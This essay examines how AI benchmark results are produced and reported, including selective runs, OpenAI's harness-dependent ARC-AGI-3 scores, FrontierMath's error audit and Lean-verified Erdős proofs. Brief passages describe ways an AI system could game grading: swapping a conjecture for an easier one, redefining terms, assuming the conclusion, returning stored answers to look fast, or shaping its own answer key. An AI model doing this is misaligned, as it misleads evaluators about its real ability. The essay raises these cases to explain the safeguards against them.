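A developer that tests its own model decides which runs to report. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of six runs will on average be 2.5 points above the model's true average, even if the developer reports that run's score truthfully. The pharmacists usually take the test only once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, states in a note to its results table that each score is the highest at any level of reasoning effort.

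Five figures in that announcement also changed after publication, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which cites a Fortune journalist's comparison of archived copies. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry a few points of noise, and two of the changes raised scores for Anthropic's models. TNW also quotes two Stanford researchers, one of them Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the evaluation cards proposal. They complained that the documentation for the hallucination test did not even give the number of items.

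On a verified leaderboard, an outside organisation runs the models itself, under published conditions and preferably on questions the developers have never seen. ARC Prize does this with its private games. In July 2026, NIST started a similar programme that tests models on datasets developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Readers can then compare the models without trusting each company's choice of settings. For a claim about people, the outside organisation should also recruit and test the people, because a weak human sample can make a model look better just as effectively as favourable settings can.

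Outsiders have weaknesses too. They know less about how to get good results from a particular model, and a test that suits every model equally may not suit any of them well. OpenAI made this complaint about ARC-AGI-3.

### One model, two scores

The official harness for those games used to discard a model's private reasoning after every move and drop the oldest part of the record once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material. The model also produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the published game records that the average human tester had scored 48%.

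When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it on private games with two harnesses and published both sets of results the same day. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all developers, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

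| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest effort setting than without it at the highest. The best adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

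OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%, and mentioned in a footnote that the score came from a different harness. Its table put this score next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. As TNW points out, the like-for-like comparison, with both models on the Standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but part of the gap in OpenAI's table comes from the harness.

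ARC Prize now reports both scores on its leaderboard and uses them for different purposes. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize also found that Astra, at maximum effort with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and concluded that the model had surpassed human parity in action efficiency. But it does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

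The adapter score is easier to justify for comparing Astra with people, because people also keep their reasoning from one move to the next. The Standard score is the right one for comparing different companies' models until the others have been tested with equivalent adapters. Both scores measure Astra together with a particular harness and level of effort, not the model alone.

OpenAI could defend the narrower claim that, with its own memory features and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median first-time player who completed them. Unlike "human parity", that claim specifies the system, the people and the measure.

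## When the model is better than the people checking it

Every check on the developer's answer key assumes that somebody will recognise the right answer on seeing it. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the drug questions, the pharmacist who checks it is right on 85%, and their mistakes are independent. Then only the model is right on about 14% of the questions (0.95 × 0.15), and only the pharmacist is right on about 4% (0.85 × 0.05). When exactly one of them is right, it is the model more than three times out of four, so a developer who always accepted the pharmacist's answer in those cases would usually choose the wrong one. But the developer can't always accept the model's answer either, because measuring its 95% accuracy requires a trustworthy key.

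Something close to this happened with Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath.

### How FrontierMath was built

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the problems as original and "crafted and vetted by expert mathematicians". A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, more than 60 mathematicians contributed, and each problem in Tier 4, the hardest group, came out of a project lasting several weeks. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4, and all but 12 were private.

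A model answers by submitting a short Python program that returns a number or another mathematical object, which a computer compares with the answer key. Marking therefore takes little effort, and most answers are too large or complicated to guess. But if the question's author makes a mistake in the derivation, the key will contain a wrong answer that looks as plausible as the right one. To rule out such a mistake, a reviewer might have to redo much of the author's work.

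OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the company has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1 to 3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

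Models' answers had been revealing flaws in the problems for some time. In January 2026 Epoch AI repaired the automatic grader for one Tier 4 problem and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved it. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records a public problem with a mistake in its wording. Several models had correctly answered the question as written instead of the one its author meant.

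Models sometimes solved problems in ways the problem writers had not anticipated. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone accepts models' solutions to two of his problems as valid but notes that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. The answer key was right in these cases, but a correct answer was weaker evidence of the reasoning the problem was supposed to test.

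### The audit of 2026

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. It released version 2 on 12 June.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
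| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

A third of 350 is about 117 problems, but Epoch ended up changing or removing 147, so either the reviewers found more errors or the models flagged more after the May announcement. In its notices, Epoch doesn't name the models or explain how people checked each flag, so outsiders can't easily judge how independent the human check was.

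Epoch AI had not expected errors in as many as 42% of the problems. Its earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, assumed 10%, a cautious figure given that Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. The analysis concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the day. Faulty problems could account for that entire group, so the models' apparent limit may have been largely due to errors in the answer key.

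Model rankings stayed similar on version 2, but all scores rose, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The effect of the corrections alone is harder to estimate. Digital Applied took figures from secondary leaderboards, where GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4 before the update and 72.5% after it, and attributed most of the rise to the corrections. Those percentages correspond to about 17 of 48 private problems and 29 or 30 of 41. Epoch corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4, so the corrections could explain the rise only if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards. Different settings or ordinary variation between runs probably contributed too.

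In a 2025 competition at MIT, teams of strong undergraduates and experts averaged 19% on 23 problems from Tiers 1 to 3. If errors were as common among those problems as among the rest, about ten were faulty, so the 19% average isn't comparable with a model's score on version 2.

### Is this self-assessment again?

A model that flags errors in a benchmark is helping to revise the answer key used to grade it. If Epoch had accepted every flag automatically, the new scores would partly measure how consistent the models' answers were with their own flags.

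A flag differs from a confidence rating, though, because it can come with a reason that people can check. For example, a model might flag a formula in the author's solution because it fails when n is 2. A mathematician who missed this in an hour's reading can confirm it in a minute by substituting 2. People can therefore validate corrections that they would not have found themselves. This only works when the reasons are short enough to follow. If an objection depends on forty pages of new mathematics, the reviewer still can't tell whether it is right.

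Reviewers may also accept a persuasive objection that is wrong. A developer can measure this by mixing in some false ones. Suppose reviewers receive 100 flags from models and 20 invented objections to sound problems, and they accept 80 of the first and 3 of the second. If they accept every correct flag and 15% of the false ones (3/20), then the number of correct flags, x, satisfies

x + 0.15 × (100 − x) = 80,

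so x is about 76, and three or four of the accepted corrections are mistakes. Blind solving, where a mathematician can manage it, would be safer still.

Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. If three models each wrongly flag 10% of sound problems, and do so independently, all three will wrongly flag only one sound problem in a thousand. But models learn from similar sources, so the real rate is presumably higher. The similar rankings on version 2 suggest that the audit did not favour one company's model, but mistakes shared by all the leading models would make them all look better relative to people without changing the rankings.

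The developer could also keep the model under test out of the audit, or publish its score with and without the corrections it proposed.

### What a new benchmark has to give up

Correcting FrontierMath made it more accurate but left the best models little room to score higher. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), published a few weeks before version 2, argues that a whole type of test has the same problem. These tests combined four features: the tasks were text-only, people could do them in several hours, the answers were easy to grade, and experts did better than models. Epoch advises anyone designing a new reasoning benchmark to give up at least one of the four.

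Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models which step in the instructions first used each part. The best models scored about 40%, while people seemed to manage the task in well under half an hour. Visual tests may not stay hard for long, however. Epoch's article also lists ARC-AGI among the visual benchmarks where models still had room to improve, and four months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the latest version using OpenAI's own memory features.

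Epoch AI suggested games as an alternative to short tasks, since people improve at them over many rounds. It then built EBR-bench around a complex board game, and the July 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* reports that AI struggles to learn from experience on it. This result supports the suggestion, although longer tasks also make measuring human performance much more expensive.

To make grading easy, Epoch AI recommends using institutions in which people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. The comparison with people was about as fair as possible, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* explains that it was uninformative because the problems were the wrong difficulty. The five that the AI systems solved were easier than one an earlier system had already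 solved, and the sixth was much harder.

The First Proof project used mathematicians' own unpublished results as problems. Thirty referees assessed 39 AI proofs without knowing which system had written them, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing proof. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system scored 6 out of 10. If the human standard is that each problem's author had solved it, the headline has the same weakness as the claim about experts on Humanity's Last Exam, because no single mathematician had to solve all ten problems.

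The remaining option is to set tasks that nobody knows how to do. Epoch's example is FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can test. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two people first got a solution to one of these problems from GPT-5.4 Pro, and that three other models could then solve it at least some of the time.

The rule that one of the four ingredients has to go has exceptions. Models still get some short text questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. Epoch accepts this but finds such questions increasingly rare and doubts that they matter much in practice.

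### Proofs that a computer can check

Open Problems avoids human marking only when the solution is an object that is easy to test, such as a particular graph. Most open questions in mathematics call for a proof instead. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore requires proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step, so a proof can be checked even if nobody can follow it.

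The problems come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed or popularised many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were still open in August 2026. He wanted problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours to prove or disprove it.

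A separate checker, Comparator, keeps its own copy of each conjecture. A model can't replace the conjecture with an easier one, redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial, or add the conclusion as an assumption. Comparator also rechecks the whole proof with the kernel, without relying on anything the model compiled.

In the first run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved Problem 1, a conjecture from 1931 about sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The disproof didn't count because Epoch had tracked Astra's spending using another model's prices, and the attempt actually cost $405.

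Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five of the conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

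Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 every time, for less than $300 per attempt, which suggests that its two successes out of 68 were not luck. Problems 548 and 571 show that a single failed attempt proves little. The extra successes were expensive because all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved as of 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. This is not a score of 25%, because outside solutions didn't follow the benchmark's limits on attempts and spending. Later models may also have been trained on the published proofs. Epoch can account for that by comparing those models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended.

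These results don't give a human baseline either. A mathematician given three days to settle a famous open problem would almost certainly fail, so a model that scores zero isn't necessarily worse than a mathematician. Astra settled questions that specialists had left open for decades, which is stronger evidence of ability than beating the average human score on most benchmarks. But this doesn't show how Astra compares with a mathematician at other parts of the job, such as finding questions worth asking.

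### What people still have to decide

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that the statement is the one they meant. One of the 68 conjectures holds that for every whole number n above 2, 4/n is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/x. Suppose someone translating it into Lean forgot the words "above 2". For n = 1, the three fractions would have to add up to 4, but their sum is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, which is less than 2. A model could disprove the faulty version at once, and Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the real conjecture would be no closer to a solution.

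An ambiguous word can cause the same trouble. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent worked on Erdős Problem 741, part of which depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. Only a person can decide which definition Erdős meant.

Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures supplied 50 of the 68 statements. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that "errors may exist" because Epoch's staff are not Lean experts, and that Epoch is seeking further review. Lean itself may also contain bugs, although Epoch expects them to let a false proof through very rarely.

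Requiring Lean also makes the task harder. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines were needed because the proof relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library. A model may therefore find a correct argument and still score zero because it can't write the argument in Lean.

Bloom admits that his choice of problems is personal too. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, one of his favourite topics, so a single new idea might solve several at once. People also have to work out what the proofs contribute. Bloom considers the proof of Problem 571 the hardest of Astra's five and expects mathematicians to need some time to understand how it relates to earlier work.

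### Letting the outcome decide

Outside mathematics, a measured result can sometimes take the place of a proof. AlgoTune, one of the benchmarks that Epoch AI recommends, measures how much an AI system can speed up numerical programs. If a program takes 60 seconds and the model's version takes 20, the new version is three times as fast, even if no engineer understands why. Human programmers can attempt the same task and have their versions timed on the same machine. Scores aren't capped at expert level, because a faster program is always better. People still have to choose the programs and check that the faster versions give correct results, since a program could also run quickly by returning stored answers.

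Our developer could test drug knowledge with forecasts. Suppose 200 patients are about to start a risky combination, and the pharmacists and the model each estimate every patient's chance of serious bleeding within 30 days. If p is the estimate, and y is 1 for a patient who bleeds and 0 for one who doesn't, each estimate gets a penalty of (p − y)². For a patient who bleeds, an estimate of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 and an estimate of 20% gets 0.64. Whoever has the lower average penalty does better on the test, and nobody needs to know the right answers when the estimates are made.

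Such a test needs many patients, because if only ten of the 200 bleed, two or three can change the result. It also fails if people act on the forecasts. A pharmacist who sees a 70% risk will change the prescription, the patient will not bleed, and an accurate warning will look like a mistake. The hospital can't withhold the safer drug for the sake of a benchmark, so it would do better to use the records of past patients whose outcomes neither the pharmacists nor the model has seen.
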